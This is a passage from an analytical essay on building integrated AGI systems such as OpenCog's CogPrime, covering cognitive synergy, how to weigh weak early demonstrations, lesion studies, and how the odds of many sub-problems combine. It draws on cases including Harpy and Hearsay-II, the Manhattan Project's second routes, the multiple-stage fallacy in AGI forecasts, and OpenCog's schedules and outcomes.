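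Goertzel also suggests that good partner components are similar enough to translate between easily, but not so similar that they fail in the same situations. He offers these ideas as conjectures and expects that turning them into theorems will take much more work. A team can already use them to test two components without waiting for the other eight, by measuring how often both get stuck in the same situations and how much effort it takes to translate between them.

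### Integration as a research problem

In the CogPrime overview, Goertzel was more pessimistic about early testing. He wrote that the system is hard to test meaningfully until nearly all of it exists and works together. Testing PLN, MOSES or concept blending alone "may be interesting computer science", he wrote, but reveals little about CogPrime as a design for a thinking machine. Even a successful demonstration of the blocks task he described would be ambiguous to an outsider because, as he conceded, a narrow program could do that one task with far less effort. He estimated that refining, implementing and testing such a design would take at least dozens of expert years. Most of that work would come before the first informative result.

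Goertzel thought that AI mainly lacked the right way to combine its methods. Separate research communities had developed the existing algorithms from different theories and tuned them for different tasks. He called making them cooperate closely the "secret sauce". On this view, the hardest problem is connecting the components, which a list of them would not show.

Thórisson (2007), in *Integrated A.I. systems*, argued that researchers should take integration more seriously as a fundamental problem. Humans and animals get their wide range of abilities from a large set of different, tightly connected mechanisms, and he believed that a builder of general intelligence would have to reproduce a substantial part of that set. He warned against thinking that the right kind of glue would be enough, writing that with mental faculties one would be gluing together between 100 and 100 million different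 materials, depending on the level of detail. His proposals included tools for building large architectures, a method for designing real-time systems, and ways for research groups to share code.

Some of the difficulty may not belong to any one component. Thórisson and Nivel, in *Holistic Intelligence*, point out that attention, learning and a sense of time seem to affect a large share of all mental operations, and argue that ordinary software methods, which build a system from separate components, are inadequate for such features. CogPrime has a component for attention, ECAN, which sets priorities by distributing an artificial currency among the items in memory. But PLN and MOSES have to use those priorities sensibly, and ECAN has to learn from their work which items were useful. A team could test the currency rules thoroughly and still not know whether the system attends to the right things.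 If Thórisson and Nivel are right, a list of thesis-sized problems with one entry per component will omit some of the hardest problems.

### When a small improvement needs a different mechanism

Builders usually expect to improve a mediocre system by adjusting it. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, doubted that this would work. In a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, he sympathized with their argument but thought the problem was worse than they did.

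Builders need the mapping from a system's mechanisms to its behaviour to be smooth, so that a small change in the mechanisms is enough to make the behaviour slightly better. Loosemore believed that this mapping is extremely rough in many places. The mechanisms that would produce slightly better behaviour may be so different from the current ones that nobody can reach them by tuning. Programmers would keep adjusting parameters without making progress or knowing why. He expected this problem to be common, and to occur within components as well as between them.

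A team in such a trap would have particular trouble recognising it, because no component would have failed. The system would already work to some extent and its next improvement would look small, so the remaining work would seem modest.

Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky internally. But he thought careful, creative analysis could find designs that work anyway, and the team would then tune their parameters by experiment. Loosemore preferred to stay as close as possible to human psychology. He argued that evolution had already found a region of designs where the mapping is relatively smooth, and that builders could take advantage of that. Neither had measurements of how rough the mapping is.

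Goertzel's answer seems the weaker of the two, because analysis can guide a design only if the analyst can predict how details affect the whole, and trickiness makes that difficult. His answer also fits badly with his 2010 argument that the whole should reach human-level AGI if the parts worked vaguely as expected. If small details of construction decide whether general intelligence appears, parts that work vaguely as expected may not be good enough.

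### How much a weak demonstration should count

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes it possible to work out how much protection the synergy argument gives a design. Suppose an investor thinks a design has a 30 percent chance of being sound, meaning that the completed system would work. The team then gives a weak demonstration of a partly built version. Assume that unsound designs give weak demonstrations 95 percent of the time. The investor also needs to know how often sound designs do so, and Goertzel and Wigmore's argument implies that the answer is nearly always. If it is 90 percent, then

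P(sound | weak) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.270 / 0.935 ≈ 29%

and the investor should hardly change her mind. If sound designs usually produce good early results, and only 30 percent of them give weak demonstrations, the same calculation gives 0.090 / 0.755, or about 12 percent. The investor can also calculate what a strong demonstration would be worth:

| How often sound designs give weak demonstrations | Chance of soundness after a weak demonstration | Chance of soundness after a strong demonstration |
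|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29% | 46% |
| 30% | 12% | 86% |

So Goertzel and Wigmore's conclusion follows from their assumptions. On those assumptions, though, even a sound design produces a strong demonstration only one time in ten, and the investor who sees one should still think the design slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. A team that dismisses its weak results in this way also gives up its best means of showing, before the work is finished, that it is on the right path. Everyone's confidence stays close to where it started, which for CogPrime was the builders' own judgment.

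The starting figure of 30 percent is also probably generous, because if general intelligence is tricky, most designs drawn up in advance will get some crucial detail wrong. If the investor started from 10 percent, and sound designs gave weak demonstrations 90 percent of the time, the investor would end at about 9.5 percent.

The protection should also weaken as the system nears completion. In the discussion under the post, Goertzel described a test that he thought might be hard to cheat, in which AGI systems would have to learn a wide variety of unannounced tasks. He predicted that most systems would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve in a large jump, and progress steadily after that. If a team joined all ten of its components and saw no jump, it could no longer blame missing components. This makes the hypothesis testable, provided that the team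 has said in advance how large a jump it expects and which components it needs, so that it can't later claim another one is missing.

Goertzel's scale of progress is hard to reconcile with that prediction. In the overview, he lists 14 areas of competence for a humanlike AGI, including perception, memory, reasoning, planning and social interaction, with example tasks for a robot in a preschool. The robot shows that it can use tools by poking a ball out of a corner with a stick. In a test of whether it understands other minds, Cassio sees a ball in the red box and leaves the room, and Ben then moves the ball to the blue box. The robot has to predict that Cassio will look in the red one. On Goertzel's scale, a system that did well on 25 percent of the measures could reasonably claim "interesting AGI progress". Success in half of the areas would be very substantial progress, and a system that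 succeeded in 90 percent would be almost there. But if capability stays near zero until the last few components are in place, few systems should ever be at the halfway mark.

The conflict may be only apparent. Areas of competence are not components, so a system with every component in place might still become competent in one area after another, as a child does. Goertzel also meant the scale for his own team, whose members know how the system works and can tell a general method from a trick, and he didn't claim it would convince a sceptic. On this reading, though, the scale is useful mainly after the components have been combined, and outsiders have to trust the team's account of how the system achieved its results. Loosemore had suggested that a system should come with a history of how it learned each skill. Goertzel replied that somebody could program the finished skill and have the system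 reveal it in stages. In his 2014 survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he still considered measures of partial progress controversial and problematic.

### Building a whole system early

Because isolated parts reveal so little, a team can try to keep a complete system at every stage. The roboticist Brooks argued for this in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), saying that the system should have real sensors and real actions at each stage and that builders should add abilities to it one at a time. He had already put the idea in the title of a 1989 chapter, *How to build complete creatures rather than isolated cognitive simulators*.

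Brooks's mobile robots of the 1980s followed this rule. The lowest layer of control only used sonar readings to keep the robot from hitting things. Once that worked, he left it running and added a second layer that made the robot wander. A third layer chose distant places and steered toward them, while the lowest layer went on avoiding obstacles. If the robot began to fail after an addition, the likely cause was the new layer or its connection to the old ones. Evolution worked under a similar constraint, since each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had. A mouse's brain is much smaller than ours, but it controls a complete animal.

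The rule helps builders find integration failures early, but it doesn't make the later abilities any easier to build. One robot from Brooks's laboratory could find empty drink cans in offices and carry them away, but adding layers did not lead to language or abstract reasoning. Goertzel could fairly object that a design chosen because it works at every stage may never reach the final goal, and that a design that could reach it may produce no demonstrable results until late in development.

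The builders of an integrated design can apply the idea less strictly by making a thin version of the whole system before they perfect any part. For the blocks task, this version might have a parser that handles fifty sentences, a memory of a few thousand items, a reasoning component with a handful of rules, a program learner that considers only very short programs, and a simulated table with ten blocks. The structures it built would be dull, but every component would have to send requests to the others and use the replies, so the team could discover in the first year that PLN cannot use what MOSES returns. OpenCog's virtual dog was perhaps the closest the project had come to this.

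A thin version can't show whether the components will prune each other's searches well enough on large problems. To find out, the team has to enlarge the task in steps and record how the running time grows. It also has to decide what to do if the thin version performs badly, since Goertzel and Wigmore would expect even a sound design to do so. The team can still check whether requests and replies between components work as intended, even if the final structure is poor.

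Once a whole system is running, the team can measure what a component contributes by removing it. Pat Langley and Elena Messina recommended experiments of this kind in *Experimental Studies of Integrated Cognitive Systems* (2004). Researchers often call them lesion studies, by analogy with studies of brain damage. To look for synergy between two components, a team needs to test all four combinations. Suppose it obtained these results:

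| Components running with the rest of the system | Tasks completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither PLN nor MOSES | 10 |
| PLN only | 25 |
| MOSES only | 20 |
| Both | 70 |

The system completes 10 tasks without PLN or MOSES. Adding PLN alone raises the total by 15, and adding MOSES alone raises it by 10. If these gains just added up, the full system would complete 35 tasks. It completes 70, so the other 35 come from the two working together. If it completed only about 35, the team would have two useful programs but no sign of synergy on these tasks.

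Such results can mislead, since a system may collapse without MOSES only because PLN is waiting for a reply that never comes. The team can reduce this problem by replacing MOSES with a crude substitute, such as a random search, that returns answers in the right format. Testing every combination of ten components would take 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the system, so in practice a team would test the pairs the design depends on most. CogPrime's builders would presumably start with PLN and MOSES.

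### Harpy and Hearsay-II

In 1976 two speech systems from Carnegie Mellon University, one with a modular design and one with a simpler design, handled spoken requests for documents. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded five years of work on programs that could understand connected speech. Its target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with errors of meaning in fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Both systems had a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

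Hearsay-II had much in common with an integrated cognitive architecture. Separate modules handled sounds, syllables, words and grammar. Each read hypotheses from a shared memory, the blackboard, and added new ones, while a scheduler selected which module ran next. A module that found a likely phrase could help another identify an unclear word.

Harpy had no such exchange between modules while it was running. Its builders compiled the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar in advance into one network of about 15,000 states. Each complete path through the network represented a permitted sentence. Harpy compared the recording with many paths at once and kept only the most promising.

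Dennis Klatt reported the results in his 1977 review of the programme. The company BBN and the System Development Corporation (SDC) also entered systems with several cooperating modules. The middle column gives the average number of words that the grammar allowed at each point in a sentence, a rough measure of difficulty.

| System | Possible next words | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | about 33 | 95% |
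| Hearsay-II | about 33 | 91% |
| Hearsay-II, with a wider grammar | about 46 | 74% |
| BBN's system (HWIM) | nearly 200 | 44% |
| SDC's system | about 100 | 24% |

Harpy won, but its lead in accuracy over Hearsay-II is weak evidence. Harpy was tested on 184 sentences from five speakers and Hearsay-II on only about two dozen from one speaker, so one more correct answer from Hearsay-II would have erased the lead. The difference in computation is stronger evidence, since Hearsay-II used about three times as much per second of speech. The BBN and SDC systems scored far lower, but their grammars allowed many more continuations, so their scores don't show that modularity reduced accuracy.

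Goertzel and Wigmore's argument predicts a result like this one. Harpy was a simpler system for a particular task, and a modular system might lose to it and still be a better start toward a more general one. Designers later used blackboards for other problems, such as interpreting sonar signals. But the modular approach never caught up in speech recognition. For decades the leading recognisers searched a network for the best path, much as Harpy had, but used statistics from large collections of recordings instead of hand-made knowledge.

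## How the odds of many sub-problems combine

Goertzel believed in 2010 that the parts of CogPrime were very likely to work roughly as expected. A builder can be right about this for every part and still be wrong to expect the whole to work. Goertzel gave neither odds nor a number of parts, so suppose, for illustration, that a design has twenty unsolved sub-problems, that it needs a solution to every one, and that the team has a 95 percent chance of solving each. If the outcomes are independent, so that success or failure on one problem has no bearing on the others, the chances multiply:

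0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The team will probably fail, although no single problem on its list looks worrying. To have an 80 percent chance of overall success, it would need to cut the risk of failure on each problem from one in 20 to about one in 90.

Experience is a poor guide to which of these risks a team faces. A researcher who fails on one problem in 20 still has about an 8 percent chance of solving 50 in a row. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at least 98.9 percent would take about 270 successes in a row, and nobody has solved that many thesis-sized problems.

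When such a project fails, the team has usually solved all but one of its sub-problems. With twenty sub-problems and a 95 percent chance of solving each, the chance of failing on exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 38 percent, and the chance of failing on at least one is 64 percent. About 59 percent of failures therefore involve only one unsolved sub-problem. If the team has a 99 percent chance of solving each, the project succeeds 82 percent of the time, and about 91 percent of its failures involve only one.

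In practice, the sub-problems are unlikely to have equal odds. A plan with nineteen problems at 99 percent and one at 43 percent also has a 36 percent chance overall. If the builders mistake the hard problem for another modest one and give it 95 percent, they will estimate the overall chance of success at 78 percent.

The list of sub-problems must also include joining the parts. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that even if one system is impressive at language and another at perception, people may not be able to combine the two abilities in one machine. He concludes that a model of AI progress has to represent the ease of integration separately. If the team in the first example has an 80 percent chance of joining its twenty solutions, its overall chance of success falls from 36 percent to 29 percent.

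### Sub-problems that share a framework

The sub-problems in a single design are probably not independent, because its parts usually rely on the same basic ideas. In CogPrime, nearly every component works on the AtomSpace, the shared memory of nodes and links. If the AtomSpace turned out to represent everyday knowledge badly, the reasoning, language and concept-forming components would all be more likely to fail.

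Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the framework is sound, in which case the team has a 99 percent chance of solving each sub-problem. If the framework is unsound, the chance on each is only 59 percent. The overall chance for any one sub-problem is still 95 percent, because 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. But the chance of solving all twenty is now

0.9 × 0.99^20 + 0.1 × 0.59^20 ≈ 0.74

This is about twice the figure for independent problems. The team fails on one problem on average in both cases, but with a shared framework many of the failures happen together. If the framework is unsound, the team fails on about eight problems at once, and a project that needs all twenty solved is no worse off with eight failures than with one.

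If a project needs solutions to all twenty of its sub-problems, and each has a 95 percent chance of being solved, the project's chance of success can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. If a single cause decided all twenty outcomes together, the project would succeed 95 percent of the time. But it would never succeed if the team always had just enough money to solve nineteen, with each sub-problem equally likely to be the one left unsolved.

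A shared framework also changes what the team should conclude from a failure. If the outcomes are independent and the first problem defeats the team, the chance of solving the other nineteen is still 38 percent, so finding a substitute for the failed part may rescue the project. In the shared-framework example, a failure on the first problem lowers the chance that the framework is sound from 90 percent to 18 percent:

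P(sound | first problem fails) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41) = 0.18

Even if the team finds a perfect substitute for the failed part, the chance of solving the other nineteen problems is then only about 15 percent. Goertzel expected that if CogPrime fell short, the results along the way would suggest changes to it. That is reasonable when the failure is confined to one part, but a failure may also be evidence against parts of the design that the team hasn't yet tested.

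### Second routes

A team can improve its odds by preparing a second way to solve each sub-problem. If each way has a 95 percent chance of working and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 percent. With twenty sub-problems, this raises the chance of solving all of them from 36 percent to about 95 percent (0.9975^20).

The gain is smaller when every route depends on the same framework:

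| | One route per problem | Two routes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sub-problems | 36% | 95% |
| 10% chance of an unsound framework | 74% | 90% |

Sub-problems that depend on the shared framework tend to fail together. This raises the odds that a team with no alternatives will solve all of them, but it makes backups less useful, because a backup tends to fail when the main route does.

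Two routes can also share an assumption that matters for only one sub-problem. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the assumption is false and both routes fail, and each route also has about a 1 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each route alone has a 95 percent chance of success, and having both raises that only to 96 percent. If this is true of all twenty problems, the second routes raise the overall chance of success from 36 percent to 44 percent. For example, a team might prepare two logic engines for its reasoning component. If McCarthy was right that the real obstacle was describing the everyday world in a formal language, the second engine would be almost no help, since it would need the same descriptions.

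A long list of alternatives can therefore be misleading, as the post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. If ten independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one works. But if all ten depend on an idea that has only a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 30 percent, even if the team adds more routes that depend on the same idea.

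Few teams can pursue two routes for every problem. In the example with equal odds, adding independent second routes for ten of the twenty problems would raise the overall chance to 58 percent. In the plan with one problem at 43 percent, adding an equally good second route for that problem alone would raise it to 56 percent. This takes much less work than adding ten routes, but the team has to know which problem is the hard one.

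### The plutonium bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, lost one of its main designs to a hidden problem and recovered because it had a second route. In 1943 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos planned to use a gun design for both bomb materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. The gun would fire one piece of the material into another to form a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. If stray neutrons started the reaction while the pieces were coming together, the bomb would blow itself apart and release little of its energy.

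The first samples of plutonium came from cyclotrons, a kind of particle accelerator, and emitted few enough neutrons for a fast gun to work. But only nuclear reactors could make enough plutonium for a bomb. In a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured the first reactor-made samples and found far too much spontaneous fission. No practical gun could bring the pieces together fast enough, and removing the plutonium-240 would have required another enormous separation plant. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun that July.

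The gun had looked like a modest problem, and for uranium it was. Los Alamos was confident enough in the uranium gun to deliver the bomb without a full-scale test. Reactors could make plutonium, and guns could fire one piece of metal into another, but reactor-made plutonium was unsuitable for the gun. The physicists couldn't be sure whether plutonium would work in the gun until they had a sample made in a reactor, as the final material would be.

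The alternative was implosion, which the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been studying at Los Alamos since 1943. Explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium would squeeze it until it was dense enough for the chain reaction. Implosion is much faster than a gun, so stray neutrons have less time to spoil the explosion, but it was much harder to engineer because the pressure has to be nearly equal on all sides. In August 1944 the laboratory reorganised itself around the problem. It tested an implosion bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki in August.

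Implosion was a useful second route because it didn't depend on the slow assembly that had ruled out the plutonium gun. A second plutonium gun design would have failed for the same reason as the first. But implosion still needed plutonium, so unlike the uranium bomb, it offered no protection if the reactors failed.

The project also had several ways to make its bomb material. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that the government initially supported five methods and took four of them into production. In May 1942 each was expected to cost about $100 million. Separating uranium in centrifuges seemed one of the two most promising methods in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the production plant in November 1942. The five methods changed rank in perceived promise several times between 1940 and 1943, so a government that had backed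 only the favourite could easily have chosen badly. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries, which suggests that the problem was intractable only with the means available in 1942.

The bomb project could pay for second routes because its physicists already knew roughly what they needed. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a far larger budget in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the task into sub-problems that engineers could work on, such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses. Explosive lenses, which are shaped charges that focus a blast inward, became part of the implosion work only in 1944, so even the bomb project's list of sub-problems was incomplete when large-scale spending began.

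Levin and Maas contrast the bomb project with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. They say the initiative aimed for what would now be called AGI, and they think DARPA misjudged how close the field was to that goal. When nobody has the idea needed to solve a sub-problem, there may be no second route to fund.

### What a second route costs

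The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel research while at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that the case for running several projects at once is clearest when the advance sought is large, the best route is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

Scherer works through a 1961 example by Nelson. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which will need another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and will need $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it finishes a good one, or a poor one if none are good.

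| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

With two prototypes, the chance of having at least one good design rises from 40 to 64 percent, which saves more than the second prototype costs. With three, the project costs a little more but finishes sooner, and this is the best plan if each month of delay costs $1 million. In the last plan in the table, which Scherer added, the Air Force builds another prototype only if the previous one was poor. This is cheaper but slower.

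All of these gains depend on being able to distinguish a good design from a poor one by testing. Without such tests, the Air Force would have to choose between its two prototypes at random. The expected cost would rise from $90 million to $100 million, and the second prototype would save no time. Builders of an integrated AGI design may be in this position. Goertzel thought that testing CogPrime's components alone would reveal little about the whole. If he was right, a team with two candidates for its program learner might have to build most of two complete systems to find out which candidate is better. The prototypes would then no longer be cheap compared with the whole system, and one of Nelson's conditions would not be met.

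The number of approaches a team needs also rises steeply as each one's odds fall. In another of Scherer's examples, each approach has a 5 percent chance of working, so a team that wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success has to plan for 60 approaches. The cheapest schedule spreads them over six periods, with 6 in the first and 17 in the last, because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament, but each trial was cheap.

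### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Some forecasters have multiplied the odds of separate steps to estimate when AGI will arrive. In one well-known case, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, considered AI that could do nearly all human work at a competitive price and on a large scale. They divided its arrival by 2043 into ten steps and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

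| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| Industry makes good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
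| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is about 0.4 percent. The estimates behind it were two people's judgments in 2023, before much of the progress a forecaster would now consider, so the figure is mainly useful as an example of the method.

One critic of the estimate called it "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it demanded too many separate successes. The critic compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will exceed its average, but counting only the cases where every quantity exceeds its own average. If each is equally likely to fall above or below its average, the chance that all five fall above is 1/2^5, or about 3 percent. The sum's chance of exceeding its average is much higher, at 50 percent, because a large value for one quantity can make up for small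 values of the others. In the same way, very efficient algorithms could make up for disappointing chips.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which already allow for the influence of one step on another. That would be a good answer to a complaint about dependence, but the five quantities in the comparison are independent, so conditioning changes nothing. The 3 percent figure is still wrong because the sum can be high enough even when some of the five are below average. They had a better defence in their table, where the step on running costs already combined gains from software and hardware, and the critic conceded in an edit that part of the objection had been unfair.

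The critic had also asked what the 60 percent for algorithms referred to, since later steps dealt with learning time and cost. The authors explained that it was the chance of having algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". This makes the second and third figures, 40 and 16 percent, look low, because algorithms that meet this condition have already overcome part of the difficulty in those steps. The estimate may therefore have counted that difficulty twice.

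The disagreement about learning speed was factual. The critic argued that thousands of copies of an AI system could practise a skill in parallel and so gain years of experience in much less time. The authors answered that this works for a board game, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but that self-driving cars had learned slowly because their developers had to collect experience on real roads.

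### The multiple-stage fallacy

Other readers suspected that the estimate contained an error Yudkowsky had named some years earlier. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, and so about a 2 percent chance overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

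Multiplying estimated probabilities for many stages can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to three mistakes. Forecasters fail to imagine how much their beliefs would change if the early stages succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. For example, ten steps at 80 percent give 11 percent overall, while ten at 95 percent give 60 percent. A cautious forecaster may choose 80 percent for every step without noticing that the combined result is an extreme claim.

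*Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, grants that Silver's low probability in 2015 might not have been wrong. The clearer mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing before anyone called it a fallacy. The request was fair because Yudkowsky had offered one forecast that looked bad in hindsight and one that nobody could yet check. A commenter who had taken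 part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, said that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that their approach risked the fallacy, but replied that their steps were conditional and asked critics to name the routes they had missed. One reader suggested that a war over Taiwan might make AGI by 2043 more likely instead of derailing it. When one of the authors asked for odds, the reader said perhaps 20 percent. A step that counts only the chance that a war derails AGI makes the final figure too low.

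People also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying probabilities when they should. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why. In everyday life, success at early stages often makes later success more likely, and people may reason the same way about stages that are independent. Builders of an integrated design risk this error if they judge each sub-problem separately, find them all promising, and never calculate the combined odds.

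### When multiplying is sound

Probability theory allows multiplication for any chain of events, dependent or not, provided that each factor is conditional on the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In the shared-framework example, the chance of solving the first problem is 95 percent. Each success makes it more likely that the framework is sound, so the chance rises to 96.5 percent for the second problem, 97.5 for the third, and 98.7 for the sixth. Multiplying all twenty figures gives the correct chance of solving every problem, 74 percent. A forecaster who used 95 percent throughout would get 36 percent. The danger is that builders will claim the higher conditional figures in advance without good reason to think that success on one problem is evidence about the next.

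Each factor also has to cover every route to the result. If a team has two ways to build its reasoning component, the factor is the chance that at least one will work, allowing for any chance that they fail together. For a design that could use a logic other than PLN, the chance that PLN works is therefore too narrow, and the chance that some reasoning component works may be the right factor.

Finally, the project must need each step at the level the forecaster has set. CogPrime needs to keep its searches manageable, but PLN and MOSES don't each have to reach a fixed standard of pruning. Better pruning in one might make up for weaker pruning in the other, and faster computers could make up for a small shortfall in both. A builder who set a separate target for each of these and multiplied the chances of meeting them would make the design look less likely to succeed than it is. It would be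 better to estimate a single probability that their combined effect will be enough.

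## What OpenCog and Cyc planned and what happened

Nobody can measure in advance how likely a design's unsolved parts are to work together, but a published schedule can be checked later against what happened. Goertzel and his colleagues published several schedules between 2008 and 2023. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense, and in 1986 he estimated how much work it would take. OpenCog and Cyc both ran for decades, and neither reached its main goal on the terms its builders first set.

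### The estimates for OpenCog

In 2008 Goertzel wrote that the OpenCog design was reasonably likely to produce a human-level AGI within 3 to 10 years, given adequate funding. He called this his best judgment, admitted he had no rigorous calculation behind it, and said how large an error would make him reconsider the design. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that with care and luck the team might get amazing results in three years on $1.5 million a year.

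In October 2010 he budgeted for a smaller goal, a system with roughly a toddler's abilities. He wanted 33 people: about ten programmers for the AI itself, five for the software infrastructure, five for robotics, five for a virtual world, and eight for management and support. At $130,000 each they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he raised to $5 million to cover computers and an office. Over five years that came to $25 million, or $10 to $13 million outside the United States. He acknowledged that the work might take three years, or seven or eight.

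Goertzel estimated that "maybe 40%" of the design was already implemented, but his company, Novamente, had chosen most of those parts because they were useful to its commercial projects.

Ten AI programmers working for five years provide 50 person-years. If a PhD thesis takes one person five years, that is enough for ten thesis-sized problems, with no time left for ordinary programming. Goertzel expected only "multiple" such problems, so the plan was plausible if they were as modest as he believed, but it left little time for one that proved harder.

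OpenCog's public roadmap ran from 2011 to 2023 and placed "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021. It included a caveat that the timeline would be longer if some of the team's ideas proved profoundly wrong. This caveat is odd, because a profoundly wrong idea may mean that the design never works. A developer in the project's Hong Kong office was more cautious about dates. He thought nobody could realistically estimate the exact number of years, but that with adequate funding the work was unlikely to take more than about 20. He too believed that it required no major new conceptual breakthrough.

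### What the team built

The project never assembled the 33-person team. It had money for a handful of full-time developers in Hong Kong, and other work continued through Novamente and a university laboratory in Xiamen. By about 2009, a prototype chatbot could parse simple statements and answer simple questions, according to blog posts collected by Open Hub, a directory of open-source software. Companies later used OpenCog software in humanoid robots, finance and genomics.

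In January 2019, at the start of the period the roadmap had set for human-level AGI, OpenCog developer Linas Vepstas published a status report on the project. He compared AGI research to astronomy, in which anyone can enjoy the sky with binoculars but important discoveries need expensive equipment like the Hubble telescope. Matt Mahoney, a data-compression researcher, relayed the comparison in *The future of AGI* (Mahoney and Goertzel, 2019), a mailing-list exchange, and added a harsher assessment. He wrote that MOSES, the program learner, and DeSTIN, the vision system, had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. He also wrote that RelEx, the rule-based language component, was brittle and could not learn effectively from ordinary text. By his account, the AtomSpace, the shared memory meant to connect all the components, scaled poorly across several machines, and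 the team had never integrated it with the other parts.

Goertzel replied that the project had attracted less money and moved more slowly than he had hoped, but that the basic architecture was still sound. He pointed out that neural networks had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and 1970s, then succeeded once suitable hardware and funding arrived. The comparison shows that a slow start doesn't refute an approach, but it relies on an exceptional case, since most neglected approaches never make such a spectacular return. By 2019 anyone could buy the hardware that had helped neural networks succeed, but OpenCog could not make good use of it. When two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to a deep-learning library, the combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than neural-network software, especially on graphics processors.

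This was one reason for starting again. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) explain that by about 2020 the old system had become too hard to scale up and use, and that several developers wanted to rebuild it almost from scratch. The new system, Hyperon, keeps the AtomSpace and the theory of cognitive synergy. Its main addition is MeTTa, a programming language whose programs are stored in the AtomSpace like any other knowledge, so the system can examine and rewrite them. Goertzel had once concluded that AGI researchers should resist the temptation to invent languages, because many had found 30 years later that they had spent their careers on the language. He thought the risk was smaller this time because the team already knew what programs it wanted to write in MeTTa.

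The Hyperon team aimed to release an alpha version around the end of March 2024. They also saw an opportunity to reach human-level AGI in the next "(let's say) 3-10 years", the same range Goertzel had given 15 years earlier.

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that the system did not yet scale as they needed and lacked good tools and documentation. Goertzel said that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to build the large community of developers that its name was meant to suggest, and he and his colleagues described the work on Hyperon as somewhat insular. Commercial projects could bring in money but might distract from research. The team still had to write efficient software to check MeTTa's elaborate data types, and long chains of reasoning were extremely hard to find. They also acknowledged that their current systems lacked many aspects of the general intelligence of an ordinary one-year-old.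 Under the 2010 budget, a toddler-level system would have taken until about 2015.

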